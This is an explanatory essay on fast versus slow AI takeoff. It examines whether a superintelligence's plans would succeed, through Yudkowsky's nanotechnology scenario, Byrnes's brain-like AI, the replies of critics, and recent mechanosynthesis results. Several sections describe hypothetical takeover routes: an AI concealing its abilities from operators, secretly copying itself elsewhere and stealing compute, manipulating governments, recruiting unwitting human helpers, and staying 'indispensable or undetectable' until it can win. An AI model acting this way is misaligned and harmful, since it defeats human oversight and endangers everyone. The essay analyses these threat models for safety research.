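# Fast and slow AI takeoff, and the assumption that the AI's plans will work

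## What takeoff speed means and where competence is assumed

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", lasts hours to months, too short for society to respond. A slow takeoff lasts years, and weaker systems visibly change the world before the strongest ones exist. Takeoff speed determines how much people can learn along the way. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives an example in its textbook. Today, when someone tricks a language model into ignoring its restrictions, the developer can fix the fault in the next version. In a fast takeoff, developers might have to find every such fault before release, because the system could soon become too powerful to modify safely.

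The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The phrase now refers to any AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

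### Start, speed and smoothness

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, the question of when human-level AI arrives. Someone can expect it next year and think the transition afterwards will take decades, or expect it in 2060 and think the transition will take a week. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she suspects that many people who worry little about AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work) very soon, but think it will take a very long time to transform the real world. She thinks this is partly because forecasters with the shortest timelines tend to use a less demanding definition of AGI, which makes the takeoff after it look longer.

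AI's capabilities and its impact can also grow at different speeds. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define capability takeoff by how quickly AI improves around human level, and impact takeoff by how quickly its influence on the world grows. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures capability takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure doesn't depend on whether anyone puts the systems to work.

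Speed is also separate from continuity. A takeoff is continuous if ability at each moment is only slightly higher than the moment before, but the rise can still be very steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to its neighbours. Davidson's model contains no jumps, yet its central estimate is only about three years from the 20% mark to full automation.

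The terms for takeoff speed are easily misunderstood. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that readers predictably take "slow" to mean long timelines. It recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, though those words describe continuity better than duration. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* separates timelines, speed and continuity in its title, and argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. Writers also attach different durations to the same terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as Daniel Kokotajlo recounts in a note for the research group AI Impacts, used "slow" for decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. A three-year takeoff, which is slow in the sense used here, would be moderate on Bostrom's scale.

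### Christiano's output test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for slow takeoff based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. This avoids having to decide when AI reaches "human level". Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one, and so on. For comparison, an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

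A simple model shows how to apply it. Christiano used the model in reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. It treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose that human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year, while AI output triples every year in one world and grows tenfold every year in another. The figures are invented, and the first one-year doubling begins at about year 4.

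| Year | Human output | Total, AI output tripling | Total, AI output growing tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 107 | 103 |
| 2 | 106 | 119 | 106 |
| 3 | 109 | 147 | 111 |
| 4 | 113 | 225 | 127 |
| 5 | 116 | 454 | 256 |

Output doubles between year 4 and year 5 in both worlds. The takeoff counts as slow in the tripling world because output had already more than doubled over the previous four years, from 101 to 225. It counts as fast in the tenfold world because output had risen by only 27% over the same period. AI output grows exponentially without a break in both worlds, so continuity alone doesn't determine whether a takeoff is fast or slow.

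Tripling is close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff, and so are some serious forecasts. Davidson's slides give median doubling times for world output of about 21 years when full automation is ten years off, 8.4 years when it is five years off, 2.4 years at two and 0.7 years at one. Joining these medians into a single path is only a rough method, but it implies that output rises by roughly 75 to 85% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, which is just short of doubling. The model assumes no delay between developing AI and deploying it. Christiano at first gave a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own test and later raised it to 40 or 50%, with nearly all of the probability on paths close to the boundary. He also gave reasons to expect a slower takeoff than in the additive model. People and AI systems working together will probably produce more than the sum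 of what each produces alone, so some of the gains will come earlier, and computers and other capital will grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour.

Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for fast takeoffs by this standard, meaning any doubling in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, where the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

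Some people expect a path that fails the test by a wide margin. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, says he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. He would accept Christiano's wording only if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

Kokotajlo objects to the test for a different reason. He thinks world output is the wrong thing to watch, and cares instead about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. AI ability would cause both faster growth and loss of control, each after its own delay, and he sees no reason for the two delays to match. To speed up the whole economy, firms have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. An AI system that wants control might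 only have to persuade a government that the people asking for more safeguards are too anxious. In one of his imagined cases, an AGI costs $10,000 for every hour of thought. That is too expensive to change the economy much, but the system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and people lose control early. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles over one, so the takeoff counts as slow under the test.

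Kokotajlo's historical parallel is weaker. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he placed the real acceleration of world output well after that. Christiano answered with population figures for Britain, where growth averaged 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 (already fast for the premodern world) and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought. His main point still holds, because it rests on the two separate delays and doesn't depend on a precedent. Christiano's test is a reasonable measure of impact takeoff in the economy, but it can't be used to date the rise in ability or the loss of control.

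### Four claims inside "competence"

The expensive AGI in Kokotajlo's example wins over a government without making a serious mistake. Arguments for sudden takeoff often include a similar step from "the system is far more intelligent than people" to "its plans succeed". Here, "assumed competence" means the premise that an AI system will carry out every step of a long plan correctly. Splitting this premise into four claims helps because evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The division is this report's own and is not an established scheme.

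The claim of *fast-rising ability* is that AI goes from human level to far beyond it in months or less. This is called capability takeoff, and it is the subject of most of the debate about intelligence explosions.

*Reliability* is the claim that the system can carry a long plan through to the end. If a plan has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and any failure is fatal, the whole plan works about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it works about 90% of the time. Real plans are more likely to succeed than this calculation suggests, because a planner that notices a mistake can often repair it. Reliability therefore depends on catching errors as well as avoiding them. But some mistakes can't be repaired, and a plan that has to stay secret probably has several steps where such a mistake is possible.

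*Breadth* is the claim that the system is good at every skill the plan needs. A system could be brilliant at chemistry but poor at judging people, and its poor judgement would limit any plan that requires both. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that can drive cars but cannot manipulate bureaucrats will not get its cars onto the roads. He takes this as a reason to expect little economic effect from weaker systems. It is also a reason to ask which skills a takeover plan needs and whether an AI would gain them all at the same time.

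*First-try success* is the claim that new physical devices work without earlier failed versions to learn from. Suppose engineers need ten rounds to get a device right, and each round takes two months of design and one month of building and testing. The project takes 30 months. An AI that designs instantly but still needs ten rounds finishes in ten months. If its better designs cut the rounds to three, it finishes in three months, and if the first version works, it finishes in one. Faster thinking removes the design time, but reducing the number of rounds takes better prediction of how the device will behave. Whether prediction can be that good depends on how much of the necessary information anyone has before the test.

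Good's definition shows how easily people can assume these claims together without noticing. A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities has breadth by definition, and arguably reliability too, since following a long plan is an intellectual activity. But first-try success does not follow from the definition, because even the best designer in the world may have to build something to find out whether it works.

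### Which combinations give a sudden takeoff

Not every story needs all four claims. The table gives the main combinations.

| Claims that hold | Likely result |
|---|---|
| All four | Sudden takeoff in ability and in the physical world |
| Fast-rising ability, reliability and breadth, without first-try success | Sudden change wherever existing equipment is enough, as in software, finance or persuasion; new physical technology waits for tests |
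| Fast-rising ability, breadth and first-try success, without reliability | Impressive short pieces of work; long plans break down unless people check them |
| Fast-rising ability, reliability and first-try success, without breadth | Rapid gains in some fields; plans stall at the missing skill unless people supply it |
| Reliability, breadth and first-try success, without fast-rising ability | Slow takeoff, with competent systems that arrive over years |

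Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI that builds molecular machines depends on all of these assumptions. Kokotajlo's political route to the point of no return doesn't require first-try success, because governments, companies and computer networks already exist, or even a very fast rise in ability. It depends even more on reliability and skill with people. A software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms, data and code on existing chips, needs reliability and breadth only within AI research. Experiments there can produce results without anyone building a new device, so feedback is quicker, though they still take computing time.

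A fast capability takeoff can most clearly coexist with a slow impact takeoff when the AI's plans don't work on the first try. An AI might pass every human scientist within six months and then spend years waiting for materials to age, trials to finish and factories to open. Institutions can also delay its impact. Yudkowsky remarks that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time goes to bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. Davidson guessed, without confidence, that if AI systems do what their operators intend, they might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% in about three years. He expected their actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, because of the usual lag in adopting new technology, resistance from the workers and organisations that AI would replace, and caution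 about handing over decisions.

Davidson expected the order to reverse if the systems do not do what their operators intend. Human choices about deployment would then limit AI's impact only until the systems tried to take control, after which impact could rise faster than ability. This would happen only if the attempt succeeded, so the scenario again assumes that the systems are reliable, broadly competent and, if the plan depends on new machines, able to build ones that work on the first try.

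## Scenarios of sudden takeoff and the replies to them

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known scenarios of sudden takeoff. He gives reasons to think that a far more intelligent system would succeed at plans nobody has tried before. The oldest is that such a system would need very little evidence.

### Learning from little data

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in a pattern that spells out binary digits. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which form a single grid. A new grid then arrives every ten years. Physicists guess early on that the grids are pictures of a world with five dimensions. The second grid rules out the main rival theory. The third is the first to show how motion changes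 over time, so the physicists have to make a major correction. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

The alien senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. People on Earth learn their psychology, talk them into giving internet access, read a handful of their physics papers and solve the aliens' equivalent of the protein folding problem (predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence). They send designs to alien laboratories and pay an unsuspecting helper to mix the vials that arrive by post. The mixture forms tiny machines, which build better machines. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people on Earth. Humanity facing a superintelligence would be in the aliens' position.

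Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very inefficient use of his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one more bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even within this limit, twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no tests could pick one design out of a million, and human engineers rarely come close to that.

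He also notes that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and this matters more for engineering. A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the passage about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. Three frames show that a falling apple speeds up, but not that all masses attract each other. Near the Earth's surface, relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. Yudkowsky's claim may survive because it is a weak one: he said only that relativity would be under consideration. But someone who wants to build a machine has to know which hypothesis is true. If they have a list containing the real behaviour of a new protein and a thousand wrong guesses, they still have a lot of testing to do.

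Even in the story, people work out alien chemistry by reading the aliens' papers, not from the pictures alone. They learn more from the published experiments than the aliens did. So the argument depends on whether existing experiments contain enough information to design the machines.

The story also gives its heroes a speed advantage of about 60 billion to one. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to extinction risk from the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, suggests 10,000 times human speed as a minimum for superintelligence. At that speed, half a billion years of thought would take 50,000 years. But most of the time in the story is spent waiting. The protein problem took a small team "a century or so", which would be less than four days at MIRI's speed. The story therefore still holds at the slower speed if the work consists entirely of thinking.

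### The nanotechnology scenario step by step

Yudkowsky used the same plan in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), this time with an AI carrying it out. The general claim behind it, discussed in *one does not simply replace the humans*, is that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reasonable connection to the outside world would easily gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure. In his example, the AI emails sequences to companies that make proteins from them, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds diamond-like machines the size of bacteria. These machines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence might well find something better,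 but that this would be enough.

Nikita Sokolsky replied within about a week in *Contra EY* (2022). He divided the plan into engineering steps and pointed out Yudkowsky's unstated assumption that the AI carries out the whole plan without the trial and error that human inventors need. The table divides the plan slightly differently and shows which claims about competence each step requires.

| Step | What has to go right | Claims it needs |
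|---|---|---|
| Design | The parts fold, fit together and build further machines as predicted | Fast-rising ability, breadth, first-try success |
| Ordering parts | Suppliers accept unusual orders and make them accurately | Reliability, first-try success |
| Human helpers | Someone follows the instructions correctly and doesn't report them | Breadth (skill with people), reliability |
| Assembly | The parts form a working machine in a real container | First-try success |
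| Replication | The machines copy themselves outdoors, and the copies work too | First-try success, reliability |
| Concealment | Nobody connects the steps in time | Reliability, breadth, fast-rising ability |

Four of the six steps must work on the first try, in a field where laboratories have built very little atom by atom. To stay hidden, the AI must gain ability quickly, because a slower project gives people more chances to notice it. Hiding also makes the other steps harder, because the AI can't openly run a large programme of experiments.

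Yudkowsky's best evidence for the design step is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. When he first described the scenario, critics doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers. They had badly underestimated what could be predicted, since AlphaFold 2 solved much of the problem on ordinary hardware in 2020.

Sokolsky replies that AlphaFold 2 gave one stable shape for each protein, although real proteins change shape with their surroundings, and that it couldn't handle complexes of several proteins or the metals and small molecules that attach to them. Prediction has improved since those limits were described in 2022, but a larger gap remains between predicting how a protein folds and inventing a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a factory. One commenter on *Contra EY* suggests that the AI could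 narrow this gap by avoiding proteins whose behaviour is hard to predict and building from simple, well-understood parts, even if the machine then needs many more of them. Human engineers do the same, and it is a good reason to expect fewer rounds of testing, but not to expect none, because a machine with more parts also has more places where they can interact unexpectedly.

Yudkowsky can also answer that the scenario is only an illustration, so a flaw in the chemistry doesn't refute the general claim. That is fair, since neither hacking nor Kokotajlo's political route would need a new machine. But each alternative has to be examined separately, and several are slower. Showing that self-copying machines would be fast and that ordinary politics is feasible doesn't show that any single route is both.

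### Why there might be no warning

Even if such a plan would eventually work, weaker systems might change the world first. Paul Christiano argues for slow takeoff on the grounds that before there is an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be a slightly worse one with effects almost as large. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors but denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He points out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of material that could almost sustain one. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aircraft that flew 20% as fast.

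Concealment is his most relevant example. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators has a reason to behave well, since it would probably get caught. Once it can hide everything, it loses that reason, so a small gain in ability produces a large change in behaviour, and people see no gradual increase in bad behaviour beforehand. The scenario requires the AI to judge its own ability correctly. A system that wrongly thinks it can hide everything will act too early and give people the warning that Christiano expects.

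The two also disagree about what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replies that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that the reason for the jump doesn't matter much. He argues that a few genetic changes turned a brain for ancestral tasks into one that could learn metallurgy and nuclear physics, so some small changes in design must bring very large gains in generality. The comparison is good evidence that generality can arrive all at once, but poor evidence that an AI's plans would work on the first try, because people with essentially modern brains took tens of thousands of years to build a reactor and learned from many failures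 on the way.

Yudkowsky sketches how recursive self-improvement (an AI improving the system that does the improving) might lead to superintelligence without any public stage. A company uses an AI on its own research, and the next version is much better at rebuilding AI. The excited developers give it ten times the computing power. It becomes general enough to understand that it should hide its abilities, then secretly builds a version of itself elsewhere on the internet. That version steals more computing power and reaches superintelligence. He stresses that this is "not the only line of possibility" and offers it as a counterexample to the inference that if the technology develops gradually, its impact will be gradual too. It succeeds as a counterexample, but a counterexample only has to be possible, so it doesn't show how likely a sudden takeoff is.

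### Byrnes's new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues for a sudden takeoff without relying on self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a different learning algorithm, more like the one in the human cortex. He cites the brain as evidence that a fairly simple one exists. The cortex repeats roughly the same circuit about 100 million times, and the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a small genome. Yet humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets without any change to this design.

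His argument uses a formula from Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Most arguments for an intelligence explosion rest on the claim that AI researchers will make optimisation power grow faster than recalcitrance. Byrnes thinks that recalcitrance will be small after the discovery. He expects that once the new AI does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research (at most two years' work for a team of 15) to reach superintelligence. By his account, in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, AI systems do millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap.

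He estimates the calendar time at zero to two years. Training from scratch might take a couple of weeks and need about as much computing power as one consumer graphics card provides. The AI could even go from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week, during a single training run. Before becoming superintelligent, it would have little economic effect, because developers would still be testing it and language models would do most jobs better.

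Byrnes's scenario depends on an algorithm that nobody has found. He declines to defend the claim that language models can't reach superintelligence, and says people will probably find out soon. He admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits, but names a few exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably nuclear chain reactions. Christiano objects that some slow ingredient will hold the AI back. Byrnes replies that this ingredient would have to allow impressive work but block superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of research, and that he can't think of one. That isn't strong evidence that none exists, since people often find the bottleneck in a new technology only once they try to build it.

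Byrnes has a better argument about breadth. He describes the result as a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, able to share their thoughts. They might know nothing about cryptocurrency at first, but after a day of reading and experimenting with the code they would understand it better than any human expert. Similarly, a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot in a few hours, without anyone running a research project first. If a system learns this well, lacking a skill delays its plan only until it learns that skill.

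Both examples involve practice, however. Someone controlling a robot sees that its arm went too far and corrects it, and a programmer runs the code and reads the error. Neither shows how fast the AI could master a craft in which each attempt takes a month. Byrnes compares the new AI to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from scratch and passed human players with little extra effort from its designers. But AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game and could play millions of games on a computer. In Byrnes's scenario, the AI's ability could therefore rise very suddenly while new physical technology still arrived slowly.

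### Does faster thinking speed up science?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), James Fodor's reply to Bostrom, makes the case for delay. Fodor first argues that Bostrom's reasons for a fast takeoff are circular. For example, Bostrom suggests that a new AI might quickly absorb huge quantities of existing data. Fodor replies that this is how long one finished system takes to read. Takeoff speed depends on how long it takes to build the next, better system, and Fodor says Bostrom assumes that this will be short too. Fodor is right about that example, but Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years provides what a non-circular argument would need, a separate though speculative reason why the next system would come quickly.

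Fodor's second argument is that new technology needs experiments and prototypes, and thinking faster doesn't make a chemical reaction, a living cell or a social trial run faster. This applies however the AI became intelligent. He adds that simulation can't replace most of this work because the calculations are intractable. For example, an exact quantum description of *n* particles with two possible states each generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, so describing 300 particles takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead, and these often work very well, but for a truly new structure someone usually has to build it to learn how large the error is.

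The length of this delay depends on how many experiments better thinking can make unnecessary. For example, a hypothetical ten-year project might consist of five years of thinking and five years of experiments, with no overlap, and be given to an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as the original team.

| Share of the experiments still needed | Time thinking | Time experimenting |
|---|---|---|
| All | about 4 hours | 5 years |
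| One in ten | about 4 hours | 6 months |
| One in a hundred | about 4 hours | 18 days |
| None | about 4 hours | none |

Speed alone only halves the length of the project, but a tenfold cut in experiments shortens it to six months, which is short enough for a fast takeoff. A takeoff within hours therefore requires the AI's plans to work on the first try, but a takeoff within months does not, at least if the AI needs only a project like this one.

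MIRI accepts that testing would be a bottleneck, noting that a car that goes 100 times faster doesn't let anyone do the shopping 100 times faster. It argues that a fast thinker would find every test slow and expensive, and so would plan as space probe designers do, with careful analysis and cheap simulations before a few real trials. This is a reasonable description of how intelligence reduces testing. But space probes mostly use materials and components that engineers already understand, and the designers' simulations are good because earlier people did the experiments. An AI designing a self-copying molecular machine would have much less of this knowledge to draw on.

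MIRI also expects a superintelligence to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, because small things move, grow and give results faster. Tests would then be shorter but still necessary. If a useful trial takes an hour, an AI can fail several hundred times and still finish within a month. This argument therefore doesn't support a takeoff in hours, but it could support one in weeks.

Many copies of the AI could also save time by designing a hundred variants and testing them at once, if the tests don't depend on one another's results. When a second experiment is only worth doing if the first fails in a particular way, the extra copies have to wait for the first result. Running a hundred tests also takes more equipment and more staff or robots than running one, which makes the AI easier to notice.

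Fodor's remaining obstacle is infrastructure. An AI that wants to overpower governments needs energy, raw materials, factories and probably lawyers to get the permits, and he expects this to take years or decades. In the comments on his critique, Denkenberger replies that machines which copy themselves don't need conventional factories, and guesses that an ideal machine might double in number every 100 seconds. That would be 72 doublings in two hours, enough to turn a trillionth of a gram into about 4,700 tonnes if raw material and energy never run short. At 20 minutes per doubling, about the pace of fast-growing bacteria, the same growth takes a day. At one week per doubling, it takes more than 16 months. So replication could overcome most of the infrastructure problem, provided that someone builds the first machine and it copies itself quickly. Another commenter doubts that such a machine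 could survive among the microbes already competing for the same material. Denkenberger thinks that deliberate design could beat evolution, but neither has a working machine as evidence.

### Human hands and the option of waiting

Until an AI has machines of its own, people have to do its physical work. Sokolsky estimates that it would take at least 30 years before robots could replace people in supplying the AI, based on how long earlier inventions took to become widely useful. Even a pencil requires loggers, miners, shipping and factories in several countries, with millions of people in its supply chain.

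He quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, who says that no factory is fully automatic. Highly automated ones make a specific product, need physical changes before they can make another, and rely on people to supply materials and test the results. Even in a plant that already has the right equipment, a new computer chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks from raw material to finished product. An AI that hacked such a plant would mainly be able to make more of what the plant already made.

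This is good evidence that an AI would depend on people, but weak evidence for Sokolsky's estimate of 30 years. As another commenter points out, some of the inventions he lists took a long time because few people were working on them or because suitable materials didn't exist yet. Several of his intervals also end with mass production, which a secret plan might not need. He treats the human pace as a fixed property of new technology, but part of it came from money, attention and organisation.

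An AI could also get human help openly. Companies would want a capable system to run laboratories and design factories, so it might receive equipment and staff without deceiving anyone about the immediate task. It could learn from failures at the company's expense. Sokolsky forecasts roughly this course, in which AGI appears around 2040, people grow used to it, and it spends decades persuading them to hand over supply chains before it kills them. MIRI similarly says that a superintelligence would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could win.

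An AI that waits or works through people could still be dangerous, but the takeoff would not be sudden if its preparation took years and changed the economy along the way. The final attack could happen in an afternoon, but by then people would have lived with powerful AI for a long time and had chances to inspect it, limit its access or build other systems to watch it. They might not use those chances, because nothing seemed wrong.

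Byrnes disagrees about how long the preparation would take. He expects that by the time brain-like AI arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level copies. He thinks they could kill everyone after very little preparation and rebuild an economy afterwards. The copies would still need physical labor to repair power lines and make new chips, so his claim also depends on how many robots exist by then and how quickly the copies could learn to use them.

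An AI that didn't care about its own survival could skip all of this. For example, Sokolsky considers an AI that tricks governments into nuclear war. He answers that such disasters are either possible without AI or need new technology that again takes decades to develop. The first part of his answer dismisses the risk too quickly, because people can do many things slowly or badly that a capable AI could do well. But if an AI destroyed civilisation and itself in the process, that would be a catastrophe without a takeoff.

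### Many skills at once, and mistakes

Another objection is that even if an AI has dangerous goals, it may not be able to achieve them. Critics sometimes argue that developers may fail to give an AI safe goals, but that most minds would lack the ability to defeat everyone else. Billions of people have general intelligence, and none of them can conquer the world. On this view, a hostile AI would probably try and fail, and the attempt would show people what to guard against.

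The size of the second target doesn't prove much by itself, because developers don't pick AI systems at random from all possible minds. They deliberately push ability upwards. A stronger version of the objection is that taking over would require near-top skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering and running organisations, all in the same plan. Human champions usually specialise, and a dedicated chess program easily beats a general-purpose chatbot at chess. If specialised AI systems stay ahead in each field, people could also use them to defend themselves.

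There are two good answers to the objection that a takeover requires many skills. Companies want AI that can run a business, which already takes most of those skills, and general-purpose systems have tended to improve at many tasks together. Also, the skills don't have to belong to one system, since an AI could coordinate specialised copies of itself or hire outside help. How much the objection matters then depends on how strong the AI is relative to its opponents. If many similar systems exist, a rebellious one faces capable opponents. In Byrnes's scenario, one project is far ahead within two years and the opponents are too weak to matter. So the need for many skills makes a takeover harder if AI improves slowly, but it doesn't show that AI will improve slowly.

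Critics also expect even a superintelligence to make consequential mistakes, because all complex software has bugs and all known minds have blind spots. Training removes the errors that show up in training, but nobody can give an AI realistic practice at conquering the world. MIRI responds with the example of Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. But unlike an AI with a secret plan, Stockfish can see the entire board and loses nothing when its opponent realises that it is trying to win.

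According to MIRI, an AI could also prepare many takeover attempts at once, and only one would have to work. If ten attempts each have a 20% chance and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent. Copies of one system may share a false belief about chemistry or human behaviour, in which case all ten plans would fail for the same reason. People who discovered one attempt could also find the others, so adding attempts could increase the risk of exposure as well as the chance of success.

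If the first AI that tries to take power fails, developers may build a stronger one that succeeds. This reply, too, concedes that the takeover would not be sudden, though it could still happen. People would have seen the first attempt and could respond with tighter monitoring, new laws or a ban. Competition makes such early failures more likely, because an AI that expects a stronger rival with different goals to arrive soon has a reason to act while its own chances are still poor.

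## What the history of engineering shows

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario depends on machines that nobody has built, which would have to be assembled from molecules and work the first time. Scientists have worked towards machines of this kind for decades, so their progress gives some idea of how far good design can go without experiments. Other projects, including the atomic bomb and a vaccine, show what else can delay a good design.

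### Building with single atoms

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients in a liquid or gas, where the ingredients collide at random and react. In mechanosynthesis, a tool holds a reactive group of atoms at a chosen spot and pushes until a bond forms. The American engineer Eric Drexler based his vision of molecular nanotechnology on this idea in the early 1990s. He described microscopic factories with belts, gears and arms that would assemble products molecule by molecule. Each factory could build another, so their number would grow exponentially.

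The chemist Richard Smalley thought the chemistry made this impossible. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay in a cryonics newsletter that largely sides with Drexler, summarises his two objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a tool would have to control too many atoms in a tiny space. The "sticky fingers" problem is that a tool which binds an atom firmly enough to carry it couldn't let go. Drexler replied that his tools would carry small bonded groups, and that their position and movement would steer the reaction.

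*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), written with advice from the physicist Philip Moriarty, examines attempts to develop diamond-based nanotechnology. The theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They chose diamond and similar materials because these are very stiff. They hoped to demonstrate single reactions, build complex structures and run many tools in parallel by 2023, and to have commercial factories by 2030.

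Nearly all their work was theoretical. One paper simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Bonding the pair to the surface released about 3 electronvolts (eV). Pulling the tool away and leaving the carbon behind took about 5 eV, more than it took to pull the carbon back off the diamond. In the simulations, a tool with a germanium tip left the carbon behind once in five runs, and a silicon version never did. A later paper claimed that the germanium tool worked every time, but titotal found this hard to believe. The tools would also fuse if they touched.

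Moriarty, who led the only experimental team, told titotal that after ten months his group had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface. The microscope's tip often lost its sharp end. On silicon, the team could restore it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it into the surface, but on diamond they had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They changed to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The theorists' careful calculations for diamond turned out to be useless in practice because the tip was so hard to maintain, not because of an error in the calculations.

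titotal guessed that at the current rate of research Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Advocates had been far too optimistic: Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that the technology would arrive by 2010.

Since then, CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that works with Freitas and Merkle, has made progress by inverting the scanning tunneling microscope. Normally a sharp metal tip moves over a surface, and experimenters often don't know exactly which atoms are at its end. The company instead moves a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with tall molecules, each of which both images the chip and reacts with it. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms by positioning alone. They succeeded in 27 of 28 trials, according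 to *Mechanosynthesis*.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, at 4 degrees above absolute zero (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They also attached new pairs to earlier ones, making four-atom chains. The table gives their results for building two chains side by side.

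| Step | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place the first pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent and nobody repairs a mistake, the eight-atom structure works about 70% of the time. At 97%, the best of these rates, a 100-step structure would work about 5% of the time. A factory would need far more steps, so it would have to find and correct its own errors. The company has made a start on this. Its researchers can inspect the surface after every step and have removed stray silicon atoms left by earlier steps.

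These results answer Smalley's objections for a few reactions and are more than titotal expected to see soon, but they are still a long way from a factory. The researchers work in a vacuum at very low temperatures, place one fragment at a time and use up a tool with each transfer. The results also come from a single company, and *Mechanosynthesis* lists independent replication among the open questions.

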